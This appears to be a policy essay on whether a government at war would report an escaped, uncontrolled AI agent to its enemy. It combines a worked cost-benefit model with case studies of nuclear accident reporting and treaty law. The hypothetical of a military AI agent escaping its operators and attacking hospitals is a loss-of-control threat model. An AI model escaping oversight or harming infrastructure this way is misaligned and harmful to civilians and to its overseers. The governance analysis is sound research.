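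Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger Arnold describes comes from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. They argue that transparency makes an attack less likely, because rivals panic about what they cannot see. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that a state could try to avert an attack by hiding and protecting its facilities, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rivals.

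Reassurance works best for a government whose AI is under control, because the government can let others inspect it. A government that has lost control can offer much less reassurance. It can show that it is not planning an attack, but it has to admit that its rivals were right to worry.

In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. It questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress and whether anyone could monitor the limits that are supposed to trigger it. If governments share these doubts in peacetime, they have less reason to hide an accident. In wartime, the enemy has already shown that it is willing to attack. A report may add little to the danger if the enemy is already striking every data centre it can find, but it could add a great deal if the enemy has been sparing them or does not know which ones matter.

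A useful report would also give away military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so intertwined that monitoring an arms control agreement would expose both military and economic secrets. An accident report would reveal less than regular monitoring, but the problem is similar. To help the enemy stop the agent, the ministry would have to say which passwords the agent had stolen and which software flaws it was using. The enemy would then repair those flaws, which the ministry's own forces may be planning to use. A government doesn't normally lose a weapon by reporting a reactor accident.

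Fear of blame might also keep a state from reporting. The enemy could publicize the admission to win over neutral countries, or use it to demand compensation after the war. Allies might react badly too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be gravely concerned if it lets AI systems design their own successors with little supervision, because a loss of control would endanger them as well. A state that depends on its allies for weapons might worry more about their reaction than about the enemy's.

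Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that officials in a race might accept a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who would accept a risk as high as ten per cent before an accident would probably also risk trying to contain the accident alone.

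### Why the enemy might not believe it

A government that had deliberately attacked hospitals would have a strong reason to claim that its AI had escaped. An honest government whose AI had escaped would make the same claim, so the enemy could learn very little from it alone. The RAND players had a similar problem even without such a claim to interpret, and they wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

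The enemy might also suspect that the warning was an attack. An instruction to disconnect certain servers at once would be good advice if an AI were spreading through them, but an opponent could send the same instruction to trick a country into switching off its own air defence network.

The ministry could support its story with evidence, such as part of the agent's code or records of failed attempts to shut it down. But this is the information it most wants to keep from the enemy, so a more convincing report would give away more. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's data centre and report only whether it was keeping to agreed limits. They call the idea speculative, and two countries at war would find it especially hard to agree on an inspector they both trusted.

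The enemy can benefit from a report without believing all of it. The RAND players identified steps they would take whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Similarly, if the report lists stolen passwords, the enemy can check that they are genuine and cancel them with little harm, even if the sender is lying about how it got them. Disbelief is a much greater obstacle to a request for a ceasefire or a joint operation.

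Reporting by hotline also requires the other state to answer. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

### The case that discovery decides

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, doubt that promises between rivals can achieve much. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured this for its own reasons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce the policy.

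Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful about formal arrangements, but they think US–China dialogues last only when both sides see practical or strategic value in them. On this reasoning, a state at war would report an escaped AI only if it saw such value in doing so.

Fear of discovery could plausibly be the main reason for reporting, though neither pair of authors says so. A government that expects others to find out gives up little secrecy by reporting, and it can present its own account first. Anatoly Dobrynin made a similar point to the Politburo in April 1986, when he said the Americans would notice the explosion anyway.

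Promises to report may still make some difference. If a state has signed an agreement to report, others who discover its silence will also know that it broke its word. An agreement can also settle what the message should contain and name an office to send it, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1986.

A government that expects discovery might also respond by hiding the accident better. Arnold's argument about disinformation applies here. The ministry could prepare a false story, perhaps blaming criminals for the attacks on the hospitals, and hope people would believe it until the war ended.

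It is also unclear what a state at war would lose if the enemy caught it concealing the loss of control. The two countries have probably broken off trade and diplomatic relations already, so the enemy has few peaceful ways left to punish it. Neutral governments and allies still have some. The greater danger may be that the enemy takes the silence as proof that the harm was deliberate and attacks hospitals in return.

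### A worked example

A simple calculation shows where the three views part. It is only an illustration: none of the authors above proposes it, and the numbers are not estimates. It uses six quantities:

- L is the loss to the state itself if nobody contains the system.
- q₀ is the chance that the state can contain it alone.
- q₁ is the chance of containing it once the enemy knows.
- E is the cost of exposure, including lost secrets, blame and any attacks that the news provokes.
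- d is the chance that others discover the accident if the state stays silent.
- B is the added penalty if they do.

A state that reports can expect to lose (1 − q₁)L + E. If it stays silent, it can expect to lose (1 − q₀)L + d(E + B), because discovery exposes the same facts and adds a penalty for hiding them. Reporting is the better choice when the first total is smaller, which is the same as saying:

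(q₁ − q₀)L + dB > (1 − d)E

The left side is what the state gains from the enemy knowing, plus the penalty it avoids, and the right side is the secrecy it gives up.

Let L be 100, q₀ 0.5, q₁ 0.6, E 20 and B 10. Telling the enemy raises the chance of containment by ten percentage points, which is worth 10. The state does better to report if the chance of discovery is above one third. If the chance is 0.2, the left side is 10 + 2 = 12 and the right side is 16, so the state does better to stay silent. If it is 0.6, the left side is 10 + 6 = 16 and the right side is 8, so the state does better to report.

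Changing one number at a time moves that tipping point:

| Change to the example | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1/3 |
| The enemy can help much more (q₁ = 0.8) | No minimum: it pays even if discovery is impossible |
| A report gives away more (E = 40) | 3/5 |
| Others punish concealment more severely (B = 40) | 1/6 |
| The system does its owner no harm (L = 0) | 2/3 |
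| The enemy exploits the news (q₁ = 0.4) | It never pays |

In the last row, q₁ is lower than q₀. This could happen if the enemy used the report to attack the people and machines trying to contain the system, or protected some of the copies in order to capture one. The state's loss from reporting is then 60 + 20 = 80. Its loss from staying silent is 50, plus 30 more if it is discovered, so even a state certain to be caught would do no better by reporting.

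The row in which L is zero most closely matches the defence ministry's problem. If only the enemy's hospitals are failing, a government that cares only about its own country gains nothing by containing the agent. A ruthless government might even count the damage as a military gain, which would make L negative. With L at −50, the chance of discovery would have to exceed five in six for reporting to be the better choice.

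The example also suggests that fear of discovery determines whether a government reports only in intermediate cases. If the enemy's help is valuable enough, a sensible government reports even when there is no risk of discovery. If the enemy would exploit the news, it does not report, however high the risk. A promise can still matter in the intermediate cases, mainly by raising B. In the table, a fourfold increase in the penalty halves the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile.

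### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a government knows what has happened and decides as one person would. But on the day of the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet leaders believed that the reactor was intact. A colonel whose AI agent has escaped also has different incentives from a minister. If he reports it to his superiors, he may lose his career or, in wartime, his freedom, while most of the damage from the escape falls on strangers. The news may therefore never reach anyone who could contact the enemy.

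Elmgren and Koh recognise a milder form of this problem. They warn that governments that know little about incidents in their own countries could cause confusion or misperception. For example, the enemy might ask through an agreed channel whether the agent belonged to the ministry, and an official who knew nothing about it might honestly say no. When the truth came out, the enemy would probably treat the answer as a lie.

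The calculation also assumes that the state knows it has lost control. Stix and colleagues use "deviation", the lowest of their three grades, for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are not severe or persistent enough to count as national emergencies. In the first hours, operators may not be able to tell a deviation from something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory and then signs of foreign interference.

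In a war, operators would probably suspect interference from the start. If the enemy had hacked the agent, reporting the loss of control would only confirm to the enemy that the attack had worked. Even without that suspicion, operators have less reason to report if they are unsure whether they have lost control. If the chance is even, the expected benefit of the enemy's help in the example falls from 10 to 5, while a mistaken report could expose almost as much as a correct one.

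The calculation treats reporting as a single choice, but a real government can stay silent at first and report hours later. The ministry can wait until it is sure and try to contain the agent before telling anyone, as Dolgikh wanted to do at Chernobyl. By the time it reports, the enemy's help may be less useful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

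Governments can also report only part of what they know. The ministry might send the stolen passwords without describing the agent that stole them. Suppose this achieves seven of the ten percentage points of improvement and adds only 5 in expected loss from exposure. The total expected loss is then 43 + 5 = 48, compared with 50 for silence even if nobody finds out. The enemy may later work out the rest, which would raise the loss, but the ministry runs a similar risk if it sends nothing.

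The ministry could also tell someone else. If the copies are running on servers in two neutral countries, it might contact only those governments and ask them to shut the copies down. They would want to know why they should act, and they might pass the news on. Still, this could bring much of the benefit with less exposure, and a prediction that considers only full disclosure to the enemy or complete silence will miss this option.

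### Facts that would settle the argument

People who disagree about whether a state at war would report losing control of an AI may be imagining different accidents. Those who expect a report may be thinking of an AI that spreads everywhere and that neither side can stop alone, while those who expect silence may be thinking of a cyberweapon that is damaging only the enemy. Both could be right about their own case, so it matters which kind of system armed forces are more likely to lose control of and where its copies would run.

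The views also depend on what the enemy would do with the news. It might repair its networks and hold back from retaliating, or it might attack while the other side was distracted. Its choice probably depends on how much it fears the escaped system and on whether it was already attacking the other side's data centres. The RAND exercise offers some evidence that American officials would want to cooperate against a rogue AI, but it does not show that they would trust an enemy who told them about one.

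Other disputed facts are how likely outsiders are to trace an escaped AI to its owner, how soon they could do it, and what a state already at war would suffer for having hidden the escape. It also matters whether bad news reaches leaders in time for them to decide whether to report it. The history of nuclear accidents and of messages between enemies can help in judging the consequences of concealment and how officials would behave. It is less useful for predicting how an enemy would respond to an escaped AI, because an enemy might want to keep a copy of the AI but has no use for fallout.

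## Whether states have reported nuclear accidents in peacetime since 1986

Since Chernobyl, most countries with nuclear power plants have accepted a duty to report accidents, so later accidents test whether putting that duty in writing changed what officials do.

### Formal notices and ordinary messages

States have rarely, if ever, used the Early Notification Convention as its drafters intended. The IAEA does not appear to publish a count of notices under Article 2, which makes notification mandatory, and none of the five cases below clearly produced such a notice. After the meltdowns at Fukushima, one of the five, Japan provided information "in accordance with Article 3", according to a footnote in the IAEA's report on the accident (2011). Article 3 lets states report accidents they have no obligation to report.

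Most information is shared through less formal channels. Three IAEA lawyers acknowledged in a 2006 volume from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA that a number of events had fallen outside the strict scope of the two 1986 conventions. The IAEA therefore added practical arrangements to supplement the treaties. Its emergency centre responds to any event that may have radiological consequences, whatever the cause, and since 2004 its manual for exchanging messages has covered deliberate acts as well as accidents. Officials from the national contact points began meeting every two years in 2001. In May 2005, a two-day international exercise tested the system with a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavoda power plant.

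The European Union has its own alert system, ECURIE, which requires member states to give early notice of nuclear emergencies.

These arrangements let an official send a message without first deciding whether Article 1 of the convention applies. But they make the convention's own effect hard to measure, because a government that reports an accident may be following the convention, EU rules or habit.

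### Tokaimura, Krško and Fukushima

On 30 September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, put too much enriched uranium into a tank and set off a chain reaction. It began at 10:35 and continued on and off until the next morning, according to the IAEA's *Radiation Accident in Japan* (1999). The operator told the Japanese government at 11:15, and the IAEA learned of the accident at 16:00 Japanese time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chronology and Press Reports of the Tokaimura Criticality* (1999). The agency then contacted Japan. According to an IAEA statement, it sent six status reports to its member states and offered to send experts immediately. Japan said they were not needed for the time being, but it received a three-person team two weeks later.

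Fuel plants are on the convention's list, so the legal question was whether the release could matter abroad. Japan concluded that it could not, and the IAEA fact-finding report agreed because the accident had no consequences across a border. This was less clear on the first night than in October, because the authorities were then telling everyone within about 10 kilometres to stay indoors. Japan was probably still right, since a fuel plant holds far less radioactive material than a reactor and the nearest foreign country is hundreds of kilometres away. Other governments' contact points nevertheless sent the IAEA numerous requests for information.

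Slovenia reported a much smaller event faster. On 4 June 2008 the crew of the Krško nuclear power plant noticed a leak in the cooling system at 15:07 and declared an "unusual event" at 15:56, according to *Information on unusual event* (2008) by the operator, NEK. This was the lowest of Slovenia's four alert levels. The European Commission (2008) gives 17:38 as the time of Slovenia's alert. The IAEA received a report at 18:20, according to Trend's *IAEA says Slovenian nuke plant alert low-level* (2008). That was just over three hours after the crew noticed the leak and more than an hour before they disconnected the plant from the grid. No radioactivity escaped, so the convention did not require Slovenia to report the leak.

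DW's *EU Issues Alert After Incident at Slovenian Nuclear Plant* (2008) reports that the European Commission alerted all 27 member states after a leak at the plant. It was the first time anyone had triggered the EU system, according to World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy*. Slovenia's nuclear safety agency had used a form marked as an exercise. Austria's environment minister demanded to know why the neighbours most directly affected had received a test announcement, and his Slovenian counterpart called it "a genuine human error", according to DW. Germany's environment minister said he would rather have an unnecessary alert than too few. The leak harmed nobody, but Slovenia spent the day after reporting it apologising, which may discourage other officials from reporting early.

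In the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's first information came from its own International Seismic Safety Centre. The earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. At 06:42 the seismic centre reported it to the agency's emergency centre and warned of possible damage at four nuclear power plants on Japan's coast, though the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) puts this about half an hour later. The emergency centre reached Japan's nuclear regulator at 07:21. A message from the regulator at 08:45 mentioned only the Onagawa plant, which had had a fire. The regulator first named Fukushima Daiichi at 09:45, four hours after the earthquake and about three after the tsunami hit the plant. Six minutes before that message arrived, the agency had asked meteorologists to model a release from Fukushima Daiichi.

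Japan then reported in great detail, sending more than 950 messages by early June, though the early exchanges were less satisfactory. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, flew to Tokyo on 17 March partly to stress the need for timely official information, and the agency posted liaison officers there to improve communication with the regulator. Japan asked for radiation experts on 15 March and, through the agency, asked the United States and France for robots the next day. It made these requests without invoking the Assistance Convention.

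The accident arguably met the "may" and "could" wording of Article 1 on the first day, because three reactors were losing their cooling and South Korea is about as far from Fukushima as Sweden is from Chernobyl. Japan may have chosen Article 3 because the wind was blowing out to sea and it judged that no other country faced a significant dose. The IAEA passed the information on anyway, so the choice made little practical difference.

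*Learning from Chornobyl?* (Liberatore) uses the lessons of 1986 to help explain why Japan declared an emergency and ordered evacuations on the day of the Fukushima accident. Those lessons may have helped, but Japan also had an emergency law that parliament had passed within months of the Tokaimura accident. Nor could Japan realistically have stayed silent, because seismometers around the world had recorded the earthquake and a television camera filmed the first reactor building exploding the next day.

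### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

At the end of September 2017, air monitors in Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission not normally found in the air. At least 14 countries detected it, according to *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear regulator, ASN. The highest of about 400 readings the IAEA collected was 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre, in Romania on 30 September. That was too little to threaten health, but no government had announced an accident.

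The IAEA's emergency centre formally asked European monitoring networks for their results, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. It also queried the agency's 43 member states in the region, and none reported an event that could explain the ruthenium-106 cloud.

Scientists narrowed down the source themselves. A damaged reactor releases many radioactive elements, but this cloud contained almost nothing except ruthenium, which pointed to a plant that processes used fuel or makes radioactive sources. France's radiation protection institute (IRSN) simulated the release using weather data and the readings, and its *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) places the source between the Volga and the Urals. Some filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its activity in 39 days, compared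 with about a year for ruthenium-106. The ratio of the two isotopes indicated that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier.

Olivier Masson of the same institute later led a larger study, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). It drew on about 1,300 measurements, many of which laboratories had exchanged through an informal network called the Ring of Five. The study ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania, and named Mayak as a possible source. Mayak is the plutonium works near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals, where a waste tank exploded in 1957.

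Plants normally let used fuel cool for about three years before processing it. This fuel was fresher, possibly because an Italian laboratory had ordered a small, intensely radioactive source of cerium-144 for a physics experiment. Making that source would have required fresher fuel than usual.

*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the fuel could have been military by measuring the stable forms of ruthenium on air filters from Vienna. Uranium and plutonium produce these forms in different proportions when they split. Fuel for making weapons plutonium leaves the reactor early, while nearly all the fissions are still of uranium. Power station fuel stays in until more than half of the fissions come from plutonium that has built up in it. The ruthenium on the filter that had collected the cloud matched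 used fuel from a Russian-designed power reactor, of a kind that Mayak routinely processes. Hopp and colleagues judged Mayak the most likely source. They cite an estimate that 250 terabecquerels escaped (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second), probably the largest accidental release from civilian fuel processing.

On 20 November Russia's weather service reported ruthenium at 986 times the previous month's level at Argayash, near Mayak, and 440 times at Novogorny, according to figures TASS published. But the next day Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Mayak, denied that any of its plants had had an incident, as *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports. The IAEA had listed only two Russian measurements, from Yekaterinburg and St Petersburg, and they showed little or no ruthenium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA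 said it could not locate the release "without factual reporting from a State".

An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences then set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018. According to IRSN, the commission agreed that the release was large and could have come from an accident while processing fuel about two years old. Its members could not agree on where the release occurred. Russia's nuclear regulator maintained that inspections had found no incident at Mayak. According to ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*, European regulators asked whether someone could take measurements on the site and did not receive a positive answer.

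In 2019, Rosatom still denied that the ruthenium had come from Mayak. In a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, it argued that such a large release would have set off alarms and contaminated the staff, yet tests on 250 employees had found no excess exposure. It also said that the cerium work at the time of the release had used only material with barely detectable traces of ruthenium.

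These arguments have some merit. The Argayash reading was only about half the highest Romanian one, surprisingly low for a place so close to the suspected source. But stations sampled the air over very different periods, and a plume can miss a nearby monitor. Independent measurements at Mayak could have largely settled the matter. Russia's failure to allow them counts against it, though less than it would at a purely civilian plant, because Mayak also makes components for nuclear weapons.

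If the cloud did come from Mayak, it is still not clear that Russia broke the convention. ASN wrote that the convention required the country responsible to tell the IAEA. Fuel-processing plants are on the Article 1 list, and the ruthenium crossed many borders. But ASN also wrote in the same notice that the cloud had no health consequences in the European countries that measured it, and cited an estimate that food might have exceeded European limits only within a few tens of kilometres of the source. The border with Kazakhstan is farther from Mayak than that, so a Russian lawyer could have argued that the release was never significant for another state. ASN has the better case for the first hours, when nobody at the plant could have known where the cloud would go or where it would rain.

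Russia did not make this argument, which would have required it to admit the release. It is also possible that Moscow believed its denial because managers at the plant had hidden the accident, much as the first reports from Chernobyl misled the Politburo.

Independent detection revealed the ruthenium release and the region it came from, but nobody admitted responsibility. This complicates the idea that a government will report whatever it expects others to discover. The worked example of a state that has lost control of an AI used a single number for the chance of discovery. The ruthenium case suggests that this number should be the chance that others can prove who was responsible. Hospitals would notice an attack by an escaped hacking agent, but the ministry that owned the agent could still deny responsibility. The penalty for concealment also seems to have been low. ENSREG, the European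 regulators' group, published a statement regretting that the commission had reached no joint conclusion.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a missile test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. The next day pharmacies in two nearby towns reported a run on iodine tablets, according to a chronology by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On 10 August Rosatom said that five of its employees had died in an accident involving "isotopic" power sources on a liquid-fuelled engine. That description could have meant a simple device that makes electricity from the heat of radioactive decay.

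Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California, however, soon concluded from satellite pictures and ship-tracking data that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). President Putin had boasted in March 2018 of developing one. On 21 August his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, appeared to confirm the analysts' conclusion. Putin said only that the work was military and concerned "promising weapons systems", according to the Arms Control Association.

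*U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports a fuller account that an American official, Thomas DiNanno, gave in October. He said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a missile that had lain on the seabed since a failed test early in 2018. He did not think the radioactive cloud had been dangerous, but he complained about "the lack of transparency and the cover-up".

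Meanwhile, several Russian monitoring stations had stopped sending data. They belong to a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The network includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, seven of them in Russia. The stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting on 10 August, according to TASS, and by 13 August only two of the seven were transmitting.

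Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", as The Moscow Times (2019) reported. On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the organisation's business.

Ryabkov was right that Russia had no binding obligation to send the data, because the test-ban treaty had not entered into force. Still, experts interviewed for DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* were convinced that the shutdown was connected to the explosion. Two stations were working again by 20 August and had begun to send the missing readings, and the head of the CTBTO praised their operators' cooperation. This is some evidence against a connection, because officials who wanted to destroy evidence would probably not have let the stations send it later. But they may only have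 wanted time, and it would be quite a coincidence for five of the seven stations to go silent within five days of a secret nuclear accident.

Russia did not report the explosion to the IAEA on its own initiative. When the agency asked, the Russian emergencies ministry replied that the convention did not apply, because the site was not a facility "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". It added that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

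The first part of this reply is doubtful. Article 1 covers any reactor, and Berthold Moser reads that as including military ones. If the missile carried a reactor, the accident was of a kind the convention covers. If it carried only a decay-powered generator, as Rosatom's wording suggested, Russia had a better argument, because the convention's entries for radioisotopes cover civilian uses and objects in space. But Russia could not make that argument convincingly without saying what had exploded.

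The second part of the reply is stronger, because the Finnish border is hundreds of kilometres away and even DiNanno did not describe the cloud as dangerous. Whatever the device was, Russia probably had no legal duty to notify anyone.

The reply still matters for future accidents. IAEA lawyers wrote in 2006 that when the nuclear-weapon states accepted a duty to report all accidents, they implicitly included those at military nuclear facilities. Russia evidently disagreed in 2019, although the Soviet expert had sounded more willing in 1986.

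The convention explains little of what Russia disclosed. Five families had to be told of a death, and local people were already buying iodine before Rosatom made its first statement. Peskov acknowledged a nuclear-powered missile only after foreign analysts had identified one and President Trump had tweeted about it. The duty to notify may explain why the ministry gave the IAEA any legal reason in its answer.

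### Routine reporting or unavoidable disclosure?

The five cases fit fairly well with the sceptical view that states report an accident only when they could not hide it and no military secret is involved. A more optimistic view is that the convention works because reporting has become routine at civil plants.

| Accident | Could the state have kept it quiet? | Military secret at stake? | What it told the IAEA |
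|---|---|---|---|
| Tokaimura, 1999 | No | No | What had happened, after the agency made contact |
| Krško, 2008 | Perhaps briefly | No | What had happened, within about three hours |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | No | What had happened, after the agency made contact |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 (if Mayak was the source) | The source, but not the release | Possibly | That there had been no incident |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | The cause for a while, but not the blast | Yes | That the convention did not apply, after the agency asked |

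Krško is the best case for optimism about reporting, because Slovenia reported a leak that few people abroad would have noticed. But reporting it was easy, because the report revealed nothing embarrassing except that Slovenia had used the wrong form, EU rules encouraged it, and Croatia's state power company owns half the plant, so at least one neighbour would have heard soon anyway. No state is yet publicly known to have had to choose between reporting a serious accident at a purely civil plant and successfully hiding it.

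The sceptic's evidence is also limited, because Russia was the government concerned in both cases that went badly. Those cases may reflect Russia's conduct more than the effect of military secrecy. A comparable accident with an American, French or Chinese weapon would help distinguish the two explanations. None of these five cases tested the pledges that other nuclear-weapon states made in 1986.

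Five cases also cannot show how often states comply. Journalists and researchers write about accidents that caused harm or controversy, while minor faults that were promptly reported get little attention. This makes compliance look worse than it is. But an accident that a government hid completely would not be in the record. The ruthenium cloud came to light because Europe has many sensitive air filters. A similar release over the southern Pacific might have passed unnoticed.

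The convention's clearest effect is that someone at the IAEA in Vienna has the job of asking about an accident, and someone in the government concerned has the job of answering. In every case except Krško, the IAEA contacted the government before it had received an official report. In April 1986 a Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies and learned nothing. In March 2011 the IAEA reached the responsible Japanese office 39 minutes after its seismic centre raised the alarm. States might have set up contact points without a treaty, since the voluntary guidelines of 1985 already recommended them, but few had done so before Chernobyl.

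Russia was not candid about Nyonoksa, but having a contact point led to an official answer that other governments could compare with their own evidence. The United States and China could get at least such an answer through their AI incident channel if each named an office that had to reply, even if neither promised to report incidents without being asked.

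## Whether the duty remains in law when war begins

In 2019 Russia told the IAEA that the Early Notification Convention did not cover the explosion at Nyonoksa. A government at war could go further and argue that the convention no longer bound it, at least towards the enemy. The convention does not mention war, so its text does not settle the question.

Other treaties do specify whether they apply in wartime. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property applies in any armed conflict between its parties, and in occupied territory even if nobody resists the occupation. A 1922 statute on international waterways stays in force in wartime as far as the rights and duties of belligerents permit.

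The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which contains the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties, expressly leaves open what happens to a treaty when hostilities break out. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the convention, decided in 1963 to avoid the subject because it would have had to consider when the UN Charter allows states to use force.

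### The 2011 draft articles

Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, either between enemies or between a belligerent and a neutral state. The Commission chose not to presume that treaties continue, because it doubted that existing law supported such a presumption.

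Articles 4 to 7 set out how to decide whether a particular treaty continues:

1. If the treaty has a provision on armed conflict, apply it.
2. If it has none, interpret the text by the ordinary rules.
3. If that is inconclusive, weigh all the relevant factors, including the treaty's subject, its purpose, the number of parties, and the extent, intensity and length of the war.
4. As part of that assessment, check the subject against a list of twelve kinds of treaty that probably continue, at least in part.

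The analysis of the Early Notification Convention starts at the second step. The convention applies to "any accident" and is meant to limit the harm that radioactive material does across borders. Fallout is just as harmful in wartime. Most of the convention's parties would also be neutral in almost any war, and the Commission thought that a war should have less effect on a treaty when many of its parties are not involved in the war.

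The list is less helpful because it has no entry for accident reporting. The closest entries are treaties protecting the environment and "multilateral law-making treaties", which lay down general rules for how states behave. The Commission conceded that states do not agree that all environmental treaties apply in war. It relied instead on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice held that states must consider the environment when they choose military targets. The court added that environmental treaties could not have been meant to take away a state's right to defend itself. That reservation should rarely matter for a duty to report a leak, because reporting one does not stop a state from fighting. The convention therefore probably continues to apply in wartime, though a government could find some support for arguing otherwise.

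The draft articles are not a treaty and bind nobody by themselves. Caflisch, the International Law Commission's last rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2011 and has put off deciding what form they should take. The Commission's web page *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

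A court would probably follow Article 3 anyway, because judges in several countries had reached similar conclusions and an association of international lawyers had adopted almost the same rule in 1985. The list of treaties that continue in wartime has weaker support. The Commission drew it largely from American practice and legal writers' views, and it did not expect governments to supply much more evidence.

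### Is a release caused by an attack an accident?

In *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (Bratislava Law Review, December 2024), Novotná and Handrlica write that the convention "undeniably" covers an accident caused by a military attack, because it does not distinguish between peaceful operations and armed conflict.

"Undeniably" is too strong, because in everyday language an accident is something nobody intended, and soldiers who shell a reactor may well intend to hit it. But the conclusion is probably right. The convention requires the notifying state to report the "assumed or established cause" and does not exclude any cause. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage also supports this reading. It exempts a plant's operator from paying compensation if armed conflict directly caused the incident. The drafters would not have needed that exemption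 if damage from war could never count as a nuclear incident. Governments could have put a similar exemption in the 1986 convention but did not.

A state whose plant has been hit will usually want the world to know, so this dispute may matter less in practice than in theory. It would matter if the plant also made material for weapons, or if the government did not want the enemy to learn that the strike had worked.

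The attacker's government would not have to warn anyone under this convention, even if its air force could see from its own photographs that it had breached a reactor, perhaps before the plant's owner knew how bad the damage was. The convention places the duty on the state whose facility or activity is involved, and bombing is not one of the activities in Article 1.

### Who must report for an occupied plant?

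Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, since March 2022. Russia declared that it had annexed the region that September, and Rosatom took over running the plant. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the IAEA still regards the plant as Ukrainian, in line with a General Assembly resolution. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Early Notification Convention.

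The answer depends on the words "jurisdiction or control" in Article 1. Novotná and Handrlica argue that the drafters expected the state with legal authority over a plant to control it too. They think that when one state has legal authority and another has actual control, the duty should fall on the state in control, because it can find out fastest what has happened. On this reading, Russia would have to give the first warning of a release from Zaporizhzhia, even though its occupation is unlawful.

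In April 2026, several governments took what looks like the opposite position at a review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty under which states report on the safety of their power plants and question one another. Russia had claimed in its national report that the Zaporizhzhia plant was now under its jurisdiction. Twenty-six EU states and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, condemned the claim in *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The UK government added in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant's safety.

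The meeting did not resolve the dispute. The parties' *Summary Report* (2026) records that one unnamed party could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote mentions disagreement over who should report on Zaporizhzhia.

These statements do not refute Novotná and Handrlica, because the two treaties use different words. The preamble of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, as reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), places responsibility on "the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation" and does not mention control. The reports also serve different purposes. A national safety report describes how a country regulates its plants, so a government that submits one is claiming to be the lawful regulator. A warning that a reactor is leaking need not imply that claim.

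Russia would find it hard to deny that it had a duty to notify. The duty would follow from its claim to jurisdiction if that claim were valid, and even if the claim is invalid, as most governments say, Russia still controls the people who run the plant.

Ukraine probably has a duty too. The plant's licensed operator, the Ukrainian state company Energoatom, is under Ukrainian jurisdiction, and the convention does not limit the duty to one state per accident. Novotná and Handrlica think it would be inappropriate to place the duty primarily on Ukraine, which cannot see inside the plant. That is fair, but it does not completely excuse Ukraine, because Article 5 requires only the data a state has at the time. Ukraine could at least send weather forecasts and readings from monitors on its own side of the front line.

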